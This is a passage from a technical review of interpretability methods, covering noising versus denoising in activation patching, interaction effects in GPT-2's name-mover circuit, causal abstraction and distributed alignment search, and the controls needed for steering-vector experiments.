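| How the output depends on $M$ and $B$ | Clean run | Corrupt run with $M$ restored | Clean run with $M$ corrupted | Corrupt run | $D$ | $N$ | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: $\max(M, B)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
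| Both are necessary: $M \times B$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each adds half: $(M + B)/2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A researcher who uses only noising could discard a sufficient component, and one who uses only denoising could discard a necessary one. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, the natural direct and indirect effects are both zero, but the patient still recovers when treated because the entire effect comes from the interaction between the treatment and aspirin.

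The tool-call experiments by Gong and colleagues resemble the first row of the table. When they swapped MLP outputs between the paired prompts, $D$ was 92 percentage points, but the reverse swap lowered tool calls only to 93%. If the starting rate was close to 100%, $N$ is about 7 points and INT about −85. A backup route could explain this, but so could the 100% ceiling on the tool-call rate, because contributions that simply add may together exceed what a tool call requires. In logits, which have no such ceiling, the tool-call vector has an interaction of only 0.09 (7.48 for subtraction minus 7.39 for addition), so its effect on the coding prompts hardly depends on the rest of the context.

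Authors use the same names for different quantities:

| Quantity | Pearl; Vig and colleagues | Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$, from denoising | natural indirect effect | pure indirect effect |
| $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$, from noising | minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change | natural indirect effect |
| $Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$ | natural direct effect | pure direct effect |

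Vaidyanathan and colleagues, like *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026), use the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's definition of the natural indirect effect. Their main claim, that this effect contains an interaction, is therefore true under his definition but false under Pearl's. They are too broad in saying that every activation patching study has contained this interaction (INT), because their own proof shows that denoising measures an effect without it. However, denoising misses components that matter only through interaction.

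Which effect counts as "pure" also depends on which prompt is the baseline. Pearl proved that the total effect of a change equals its natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of undoing the change. If a researcher swaps the labels "clean" and "corrupt", noising becomes denoising, and the effect that contained INT becomes the pure one, with its sign reversed. INT keeps the same value whichever prompt is the baseline.

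### Why every component has a bypass

The residual stream makes interactions hard to avoid in a transformer. When an attention head writes to the stream, the result is $z = r + h$, where $h$ is the head's output and $r$ is the stream from earlier layers plus the output of the other heads in the same layer. Patching the head changes $h$ but not $r$. Later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum, so the effect of changing $h$ can depend on $r$.

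The earlier stream both supplies the head's input and carries information past the head. Statisticians call a variable in this position a recanting witness, comparing it to a witness who gives testimony and then retracts it. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives a medical example in which the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and by leading doctors to prescribe antibiotics. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if the use of antibiotics stayed as it would be without AZT. Pneumonia must then take the value it has with AZT for the direct route to survival, and the value it has without AZT for the antibiotics route. The paper proves that experiments on patients cannot in general determine such an effect.

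In a transformer, the pure indirect effect requires the earlier residual stream to have its clean value on the route through the head and its corrupt value on the route that bypasses it. Within one model call, a researcher can arrange this by saving the head's output from a clean run and inserting it into a corrupt run. The recanting witness therefore does not prevent measurement within a single call, though an agent's run raises further problems because the same component acts at every step. It does mean that the head's effect depends on the state of the bypass. Patching the whole residual stream at every position removes the bypass, but only reproduces the total effect.

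Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive what determines the size of the interaction. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in the bypass, and $\bar{H}$ the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the function that later layers compute from the stream. Then

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B.$$

INT is zero if the component or the bypass does not change, or if the later layers are affine over this range, meaning that they compute a weighted sum plus a constant. Suppose, for example, that the output is $z + z^2$ and that $M$ and $B$ are single numbers, both 0 on the corrupt prompt. If each rises to 1 on the clean prompt, then $D = 2$, $N = 6 - 2 = 4$ and INT = 2, as large as the pure effect. If each rises only to 0.1, then $D = 0.11$, $N = 0.24 - 0.11 = 0.13$ and INT = 0.02, less than a fifth of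 the pure effect.

Real models show a similar pattern. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by average denoising effect and again by average noising effect, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The results for GPT-2 small were as follows.

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Correlation of the rankings |
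|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Choosing the right name | The two names swap places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A profession changes to a gendered word | 0.603 |
| Completing a later year | The last two digits of the starting year become 01 | 0.513 |
| Choosing the right name | New names replace all the old ones, and none repeats | 0.509 |

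The correlation fell to 0.15 for choosing a name in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for completing a year in GPT-2 XL. The researchers attribute the pattern to how similar in meaning the two prompts are. The number of edited words is a poor guide to this similarity, since the agreement and year tasks both involve a very small edit. The practical disagreement may be smaller than the lowest correlations imply. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, and if most of them hardly affect the task, their order in either ranking is largely arbitrary. Changes in the order of the important heads matter more.

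### Name movers and their backups

The best-studied circuit in GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues described the circuit in 2023 and assigned roles to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name-mover heads away from "John", and the name movers copy "Mary" to the output. Two negative name movers push towards the wrong name. The importance of eight backup name movers became apparent only after the researchers disabled the main ones.

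Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupt prompt used the clean prompt's template with entirely new names, none of them repeated. The table lists seven of the heads (L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9) with their average effects on the logit difference between the right and wrong names.

| Head | Role | Pure effect $D$ | INT | Noising effect $N$ | Rank by $D$ | Rank by $N$ |
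|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

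L9H9 has the largest pure effect of any head, but corrupting it in the clean run lowers the model's performance by only 0.294, so a researcher who relied on noising would rank it twelfth. The gap is even larger for L9H6, which ranks second by one measure and third from last by the other. Of the eight backup heads, the four that behave most like name movers fall from ranks between 4 and 12 to ranks between 15 and 128.

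Denoising misses most of a different group of heads. Noising ranks all nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads in the top 26, but denoising ranks only L5H5 that high. This is partly because the corrupt prompts do not contain the name "Mary", so the name movers have no correct name to copy, even with a perfect signal about which name was repeated. The nine heads can improve the answer only when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt.

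INT shows that a head's effect depends on its context, but researchers have to disable groups of heads to find out which other heads are responsible. Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduce their results by reading a negative INT as the mark of a backup, but their follow-up test complicates this reading. If a head stands in for the name movers, corrupting it should do more damage once the name movers are disabled. For three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers, including L10H10 and L9H0, the effect changed by at most 0.02, so the name movers alone can't account for these heads' negative INT. Another backup head, L10H2, has an INT of only −0.074, but its noising effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2, with an INT close to zero, went from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

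The effects also vary widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompt pairs is larger than the average effect. With 1,000 pairs, the averages are precise, but they predict little about how a head will behave on a particular prompt.

### What faithfulness scores measure

Researchers usually judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, or how much of the model's behaviour survives when they ablate everything outside the circuit. If $Y(\emptyset)$ is the output of the intact model on the clean prompt, and $Y(\bar{C})$ is the output after corrupting all components outside circuit $C$, one version of the score is

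$$F = Y(\emptyset) - Y(\bar{C}).$$

A value of zero means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's output. $F$ is the noising effect of a large group of components, so it includes interactions among the members of the group as well as each member's interaction with its own bypass. For two components A and B,

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(\{A, B\}) = N(A) + N(B) + \text{xINT}(A, B),$$

where xINT is their cross-interaction. For example, on the year task in GPT-2 small, ablating the MLP block in layer 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, so their cross-interaction is 0.216. Larger groups add a term for every pair, every triple and so on. The 118 heads outside the name circuit form 6,903 pairs. Statisticians face a similar multiplication of effects in medicine. According to *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*,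 even with only two mediators there are eight versions of the indirect effect through one of them alone, depending on the values at which the researcher holds the other paths.

Cross-interactions can lead to a result that looks impossible. In the name task, corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Doing more damage costs less, and this happened on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Corrupting just the 118 other heads costs 1.44, and the cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52:

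$$4.75 + 1.44 - 2.52 \approx 3.68.$$

While the circuit works, the other heads improve the answer by 1.44. Once the circuit is disabled, they push the model towards the wrong name, and corrupting them recovers 1.08.

The faithfulness score of 1.44 therefore measures what the outside heads contribute while the circuit is intact, not what they would do after an intervention on it. This matters if the purpose of finding a circuit is to disable it. Outside components can also affect the output even when the score is near zero. If one contributes 0.5 and another −0.5, and they do not interact, the score is zero. A researcher who chooses heads by their individual scores and then judges them as a group is using two different measures, and predicting the joint score from the individual scores also requires the cross-interactions.

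Artificial benchmarks may not reveal the problems that interactions cause. Some researchers test their methods on small transformers that a tool called Tracr compiles from a known program, so that they can check the answer against the program. Of 129 such models, 99 showed practically no interaction for any component or input that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested. Ranking components correctly in these models therefore doesn't show that a method can handle the interactions that occur in GPT-2.

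### The case for reporting interactions

Using very similar prompts can reduce INT, but it can also make the ranking miss relevant heads. In the name task, swapping the two names instead of replacing them makes the interaction small and brings the two rankings close together. Noising then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including L5H5, which ranked second with the other prompts. The swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so it does not isolate the heads that detect repetition. Ranking by pure effects removes INT, but it misses eight of the nine heads that supply information about the repetition. Controlling for interactions exactly would require testing every combination of components, which is impossible in a large model.

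Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the interaction as a finding, following a precedent from epidemiology. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that the interaction term can describe a real process, and they illustrate it with clownfish. All clownfish are born male, and in each group one adult male becomes female. The males are the cause, the female is the mediator, and offspring are the outcome. Males without a female have no offspring, and neither does a female without males, so the direct effect and the pure indirect effect are both zero. The entire effect comes from the interaction, so subtracting it as a nuisance would remove the whole explanation.

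Reporting INT for single components takes little compute. Each component needs one denoising run and one noising run, and all components share the unpatched clean and corrupt runs. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this takes 290 runs per pair of prompts. A value near zero supports a claim that the component contributes about the same amount in both contexts. A large value indicates that a claim about the component's contribution holds only for a particular state of the rest of the model, and that a ranking based on one kind of patching may be incomplete.

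A single INT value is harder to interpret when nobody knows the circuit in advance. L5H5 and the negative name mover L10H7 both have a positive INT, but they relate to the S-inhibition heads in opposite ways. Corrupting S-inhibition head L8H6 makes L5H5 less useful to the model but halves the harm that L10H7 does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could tell these cases apart by testing the heads in pairs, and could check their interpretation against roles that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand. They propose using INT to decide which groups of components to test together, not to replace those tests.

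## Testing whether a model carries out a proposed algorithm

Mediation analysis can measure how much of an effect passes through an attention head, but not what the head computes. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing proposals about that computation. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm and specifies which part of the network holds each of its variables. The researcher then checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same result as changing the matching part of the network.

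*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general theory. The idea is to replace many small variables with a few large ones, as scientists do when they study weather and brains. Activation patching and mediation analysis are special cases. Mediation analysis, for example, tests a very simple algorithm, a chain of three variables.

### A worked example with two conditions

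Suppose a researcher suspects that an agent makes a tool call only if the task needs a tool and a suitable tool is available. As an algorithm, this has two intermediate variables, $N$ for "needed" and $A$ for "available", each 0 or 1. The decision is

$$C = N \wedge A,$$

which is 1 only if both are 1. Watching the agent cannot confirm the algorithm. A model that went straight from the prompt to the decision, without computing $N$ and $A$ separately, could behave identically on every prompt.

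The researcher next chooses an alignment map, a reversible function $\phi$ that converts the activation $h$ at some layer and token position into a new list of numbers, $z = \phi(h)$. The hypothesis is that some of these numbers, $z_N$, hold the value of $N$, and the others hold $A$ and all other information in $h$. The map must be reversible so that the researcher can convert an edited $z$ back into an activation for the network to use.

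The researcher then runs an interchange intervention, which swaps the value of one variable from a source input into a base input. Let the base be "What is the capital of France?" with a web search tool on the list (not needed, available). Let the source be "What is the weather in Oslo right now?" with no tools (needed, not available). Neither prompt leads to a tool call. In the algorithm, giving the base the source's value of $N$ makes both variables 1, so $C$ becomes 1. In the network, the researcher computes

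$$h^{*} = \phi^{-1}\left(z_N^{\text{source}},\ z_{\text{rest}}^{\text{base}}\right),$$

puts $h^{*}$ in place of the base activation and lets the later layers run. If the hypothesis and the map are right, the agent should now start a tool call in response to the question about France.

A direction that encodes only the decision fails this test because its value is "no call" on both prompts, so swapping it changes nothing. Other pairs of prompts are less informative (see the first row of the table).

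| Base | Source | Prediction for swapping "needed" | Result of swapping a direction that encodes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not needed, available | Needed, available | Call | Call |
| Not needed, available | Needed, not available | Call | No call |
| Needed, available | Needed, not available | Call | No call |
| Not needed, not available | Needed, available | No call | Call |
| Needed, not available | Needed, available | No call | Call |

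The prompt pairs that Gong and colleagues used for the tool-call vector isolate the decision to call a tool, but they cannot show whether the model first computes the need for a tool and its availability separately.

The last step is to repeat the swap for many pairs and count how often the network does what the algorithm predicts. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a set $P$ of base and source inputs,

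$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{network}(b;\ h \leftarrow h^{*}) = \text{algorithm}(b;\ N \leftarrow N(s))\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

IIA depends heavily on the choice of pairs. If the four combinations of need and availability are equally common, there are 16 kinds of pair, and the direction that encodes the decision gives the predicted result in 12 of them, an IIA of 75%. A direction with no effect and an agent that never calls a tool would also score 75%. A score of 80% on random pairs would therefore be weak evidence for the algorithm. Researchers should separately report results for the pairs on which the rival explanations predict different results.

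### Learning the alignment map

A variable may be spread over many neurons, and a large model has far too many sets of neurons to try one by one. Distributed alignment search learns the map instead. It uses a rotation, a matrix $R$ that preserves lengths and angles, and assigns the first $k$ rotated coordinates to the variable. With $P_k$ as the operation that keeps these coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the edited activation is

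$$h^{*} = h_b + R^{\top}P_k R\,(h_s - h_b).$$

For $k = 1$, this is the subspace patch along a single direction that Makelov and colleagues criticised. The researcher leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts only $R$, by gradient descent, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p\left(y_{\text{algorithm}}(b,s) \mid b,\ h \leftarrow h^{*}\right).$$

The IIA on new pairs then shows how well the result generalises.

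In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended the method to also learn $k$ and applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. They prompted Alpaca to say yes only if an item's cost fell between two bounds, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. They wrote four algorithms that all solve this task perfectly. One checks the lower bound as a separate step, and another checks both bounds and combines the answers. A third measures the distance from the middle of the range, and the fourth treats the range as a single variable.

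Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly. The two algorithms with separate boundary checks reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of at least 85%, compared with about 50% for a random rotation. The other two peaked at about 72%, against a random baseline of about 60%. All four algorithms predict the same ordinary behaviour, so Alpaca's answers alone could not distinguish them. The difference in IIA is therefore fairly good evidence for boundary checks over the other two algorithms, but it does not rule out untested algorithms.

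Intermediate scores for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) are harder to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to compute $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$ from three comparisons, each true half the time. Distributed alignment search found a location in layer 7 that matched the final output with an IIA of about 0.78. They sorted the inputs into two groups within which swapping activations between inputs worked reliably in both directions. In one group $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was false, so the output was $o_3$, and in the other $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was true.

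Within each group, a location that carried only $o_3$ could appear to carry the whole output. On random pairs, it would give the predicted output 81% of the time, because it fails only if the source's $o_3$ is false and the two inputs differ in $o_1 \wedge o_2$. The observed 0.78 is close to that rate. Li and colleagues then added $o_1 \wedge o_2$ to the algorithm as a variable, repeated the procedure and recovered $o_1$ as well.

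### Any network can match any algorithm

A high IIA often serves as proof that a model implements the algorithm. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), for example, interprets it this way. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require the alignment map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

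- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network already solves the task.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. No two prompts share an activation, so an activation identifies its prompt, and $\phi$ can store that identity in every coordinate of $z$, including the one for $N$. After a swap, the $N$ coordinate identifies the Oslo prompt and the rest identify the France prompt. No ordinary prompt produces this combination, so $\phi^{-1}$ can send it to any unused activation. The two identities determine the algorithm's output, here a tool call, so $\phi^{-1}$ can be defined to send the combination to an activation from which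 the network starts one. There are always enough such activations, because the prompts use only countably many and uncountably many lead to each output. Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer. In the tool example, the map rather than the network would compute $N \wedge A$.

The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but doesn't guarantee that it can be learned from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps, using reversible neural networks. In one task, a network with three layers of 16 units had to decide whether the statements $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_3 = x_4$ were both true or both false. With linear maps, the IIA for the separate equalities fell in the third layer, which would suggest that the information had changed form there. With non-linear maps, it was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex map also exceeded 80% IIA on untrained networks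 with random weights.

They found the same problem in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification, and the algorithm's variable was the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly from the start of training.

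The theorem does not cover untrained models, because they do not solve the task, so the experiments on them reveal a problem that the proof alone does not establish. Other results show that maps can be hard to learn even where the theorem guarantees they exist. For an algorithm that copies $x_1$ and compares it later, IIA stayed near 50%. The map fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but with 1.28 million examples its accuracy was at most 55%, even on the training set.

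Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers may miss variables that the model encodes non-linearly if they allow only linear maps, but allowing any map lets them make the test succeed for almost any algorithm.

### Can linear maps be trusted?

Researchers usually respond by restricting the map to linear functions, and this has some empirical support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks can use clearly non-linear representations, but that there was no known example of a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. In the Pythia experiments, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task.

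*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can produce false positives too. One example is a rule under which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. No competent English model follows this rule. But a model may have one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that changes the verb from "is" to "are". An alignment map can combine these directions, so that swapping in the value for "woman" pushes the activation along the plural direction. The result then looks like evidence that the model uses gender to choose the verb.

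They call such a combination a parasite feature. The model may use both directions for other purposes, whereas the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described requires a dormant direction. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever a steering direction is available and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions.

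A more realistic case is how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. The proposed algorithm has a variable for carrying the one. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29, so replacing the variable's value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the first answer to 81. Rotations alone did not align well with this variable. Adding a linear transformation of just two of the rotated dimensions made the swaps work much more reliably.

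Two further checks suggested that the model does not use this feature. In the first, the researchers moved activations within the two dimensions. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, but the answer changed along a perpendicular direction. In the same test on subject-verb number agreement, the prompts lay in the regions that produced their own outputs. In the second check, the researchers removed the two dimensions, and accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The small drop is strong evidence but not proof because, as the researchers acknowledge, other components may have compensated.

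The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of tasks for comparing methods, had proposed the carry variable as a plausible target. Comparing methods by IIA alone would therefore give a method credit for finding this parasite feature.

The same thing could happen with tool calls. If one direction separates prompts that need a tool from prompts that don't, a map could link that direction to the tool-call vector. Swapping "needed" into the France prompt would then produce a tool call even if the model never bases its decision on whether a tool is needed. Including base prompts with no tool available offers some protection, because the algorithm predicts no tool call there, while a push along the vector might cause one. But a push that is strong enough only when a tool is available would still pass the test.

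Swapping two variables at once makes the test harder to pass. For example, a tester can start from a base prompt with neither need nor availability, then copy $N$ from a prompt with only need and $A$ from a prompt with only availability. None of the three prompts leads to a tool call, and neither swap alone should produce one, but both together should. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), which presents a benchmark for measures of causal abstraction, recommends interventions on several variables because they test interactions that single swaps miss. It also acknowledges that no consistency score can rule out a map made complex enough to pass.

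### Held-out inputs, untrained models and simpler maps

Testing the map on sufficiently new inputs is a good way to detect whether it is acting as a lookup table. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used training and test sets with no names in common, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map remained perfect and the linear map scored reasonably high. For an agent, the equivalent would be to hold out whole tools and types of task, because reworded versions of familiar requests would be too easy a test.

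Testing on new inputs is less effective at detecting parasite features. The maps for gender and for carrying both worked on held-out test sets, since "woman" and "man" remain separable in new sentences. Comparing the model with untrained models has a similar weakness. The comparison shows whether a type of map can succeed without any learned computation, as non-linear maps can. But training may create both the direction for gender and the direction for plural verbs, so a parasite feature that depends on them could be absent from the untrained model, and the comparison would not detect it.

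Researchers could also penalise complex maps. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, simpler maps became sufficient: the eight-layer map worked throughout training, while maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only later. The simplest map that works may therefore be more informative than the best score of a very powerful one. But nobody has found a principled way to trade accuracy against simplicity, and researchers who study probes never settled the same argument. A penalty would also do little to exclude the carry feature, which needed only a small addition to a rotation. Removing the subspace and checking whether the model still does the task tests whether ordinary performance depends on that subspace, which none of these safeguards does.

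### When several explanations pass

More than one explanation may pass even a strict test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. When they started from algorithms instead of circuits, they tested only two. Both aligned perfectly with the network, in 159 versions that differed in where the variables were located.

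As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks trained on several logic functions at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four functions. Large language models learn a vast number of tasks, which might also reduce the number of interpretations, but the results for tiny networks cannot establish this.

Studies of pretrained models provide more evidence about where a mechanism is located than about which algorithm it carries out. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines questions that require two facts, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first fact alone. This usually changed the model's preferred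 answer from the final one to the intermediate one, such as from Scar to Simba. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each set of 12.

In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened more often when the model was unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it was confident (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two after seeing some of the results. The finding undermines a claim that one particular set of neurons is responsible. However, both subsets may contribute to the same redundant computation, so the finding does not show that the model follows two incompatible algorithms.

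A reliable intervention may be enough for someone who wants to prevent unnecessary tool calls, even if another would work equally well, but someone who claims that the agent weighs need against availability has to rule out other algorithms that fit the same results. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring explanations to satisfy several independent criteria, because preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in their experiments.

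### Who chooses the variables?

Causal abstraction tests relations between variables that the researcher has already defined. A variable for whether a tool is "needed" could mean that the agent would answer incorrectly without one, that the user asked for one, or that the request resembles those for which training rewarded tool calls. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) draws on a stricter proposal by Wang and colleagues, under which an agent should use a tool only when its own reasoning cannot resolve its uncertainty. These definitions classify some prompts differently and therefore predict different results for some swaps, so a high IIA for one definition does not imply a high IIA for the others.

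Researchers can use the data to correct a poor choice of variables to some extent. Li and colleagues started with only the final output as a variable and used the pattern of failures to find the missing ones. But they knew the formula behind the task, so they could recognise $o_1 \wedge o_2$. For a real agent, researchers have to decide what a group of prompts has in common and what to call it. Publishing the variable's definition with labelled examples would at least let others check whether the name fits.

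Some of the prompts for separating need from availability already exist. The benchmark *RealControlBench* (2026) includes 1,010 tasks in which the agent should abstain because it lacks the required tool. A follow-up then supplies the tool, and the agent should call it. These tasks cover "needed, not available" and "needed, available", so a researcher would have to add tasks that need no tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a linear probe can detect whether a tool is necessary even when the agent does not act accordingly. This suggests that a model can represent need separately from its decision, and it gives researchers a starting point for locating $N$.

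### Testing an algorithm over several steps

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a causal abstraction that matches an agent's activations with an algorithm over more than one step. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) comes close in one respect, because it describes a whole run of an image-analysing model as a causal graph in which each tool call depends on the earlier tool calls and their results. But its interventions replace the tool results rather than the activations, so they can show how much the agent relies on those results but not which internal variables it uses.

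A test over several steps would first need an algorithm that specifies how its variables change over time. Suppose that need persists until a tool call succeeds. With $S_t = 1$ if the tool call at step $t$ succeeds and 0 otherwise,

$$C_t = N_t \wedge A_t, \qquad N_{t+1} = N_t\,(1 - S_t).$$

If the researcher swaps "needed" into the France prompt at step 1 and the search returns an error, this algorithm predicts that the agent will search again at step 2. A rival algorithm decides whether a search is needed from the user's question at every call, and predicts that the agent will answer "Paris". The rival is plausible because the model keeps nothing between calls except what is in the prompt. But a second search would not prove that "needed" persists in the activations, since the failed search is now in the prompt and may itself make another search more likely. The researcher would have to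 vary that text separately.

The test would also need an environment that can respond to new actions. The swap should cause a search that occurs in neither original run, so no recording contains its result. A sandbox that the researcher can reset to the same state before each run would solve this. Real tool calls contain free text, so the researcher also needs a rule for deciding which calls count as the same action in the algorithm.

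Longer runs give the alignment map more opportunities to fit by chance. A separate map for each step of a fifty-step run would be far more flexible than one map for the whole run. A stronger design would train one map on early steps and test it on later steps with new tasks and tools. The share of runs that match the algorithm at every step also falls quickly as runs get longer. If each step matched 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 35% of runs would match for the first ten steps. Researchers should therefore report where runs first depart from the algorithm as well as how many match it completely.

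## Controls, statistics and assumptions behind a causal result

Researchers measure the effect of patching, steering and interchange interventions with a number, such as the share of prompts on which an agent's choice changed. This number alone is weak evidence, because almost any large enough edit to a network's activations will change the output. To attribute the effect to a particular variable, researchers have to compare it with the effect of a similar edit that carries no information about that variable. They also need enough independent samples, and assumptions that readers can check.

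### How large an effective edit can be

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared steering vectors with the changes that occur naturally in a model. A Qwen model had to put verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained worked examples with the answers shuffled, and the vector was meant to restore the task. The vectors were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the median difference between activations on shuffled and correct prompts.

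At full length, the vectors had 54% and 82% of the effect of copying in the correct prompt's activations at that layer and all later ones, but only 0.7% and 1.7% at their natural length. Copying in the correct activation at that layer alone also had almost no effect. The vectors therefore changed the answers without recreating the state the model normally reaches at that layer.

Other vectors of the same length had little effect in Llama, where none exceeded 8.5%. In Qwen, a vector from a different task achieved at least 61%, more than the correct task's vector, while a random vector achieved 17.5%. A researcher who had tested only the random vector would have concluded that the effect in Qwen was specific to the task.

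### Four controls and the explanations they remove

A matched null is a control intervention built the same way as the real one, but without the information under test. The table lists four kinds.

| Control | How to build it | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | Pick a random direction and stretch it to the length of the real vector | Any edit of this size has the effect |
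| Geometry-matched vector | Draw a random vector that varies along each direction as much as natural activations do | Any edit along the directions in which activations usually vary has the effect |
| Scrambled-label vector | Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole fitting procedure | The procedure yields effective vectors whatever the labels mean |
| Donor with a different identity | Copy activations from a prompt in which the variable has another value | Any foreign activation has the effect |

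Random vectors are easy to beat. In a space of thousands of dimensions, most of a random vector may fall on dimensions that later layers hardly use. Scrambling the labels is usually a harder test. For the tool-call vector that Gong and colleagues computed from 300 pairs of prompts, it would mean flipping a coin for each pair to set $s_i$ to 1 or −1, and computing

$$v_0 = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300} s_i\left[h(x_i^c) - h(x_i^*)\right].$$

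The researcher would scale $v_0$ to the length of the real vector and apply it at the same layer and position. The prompts and the averaging stay the same, but $v_0$ does not consistently point from analysis verbs to execution verbs.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports a case that passes such tests. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). On new two-choice questions, the real steering vectors moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction. The null vectors had an average effect close to zero, even the random ones that Raj had scaled to disturb predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vectors did.

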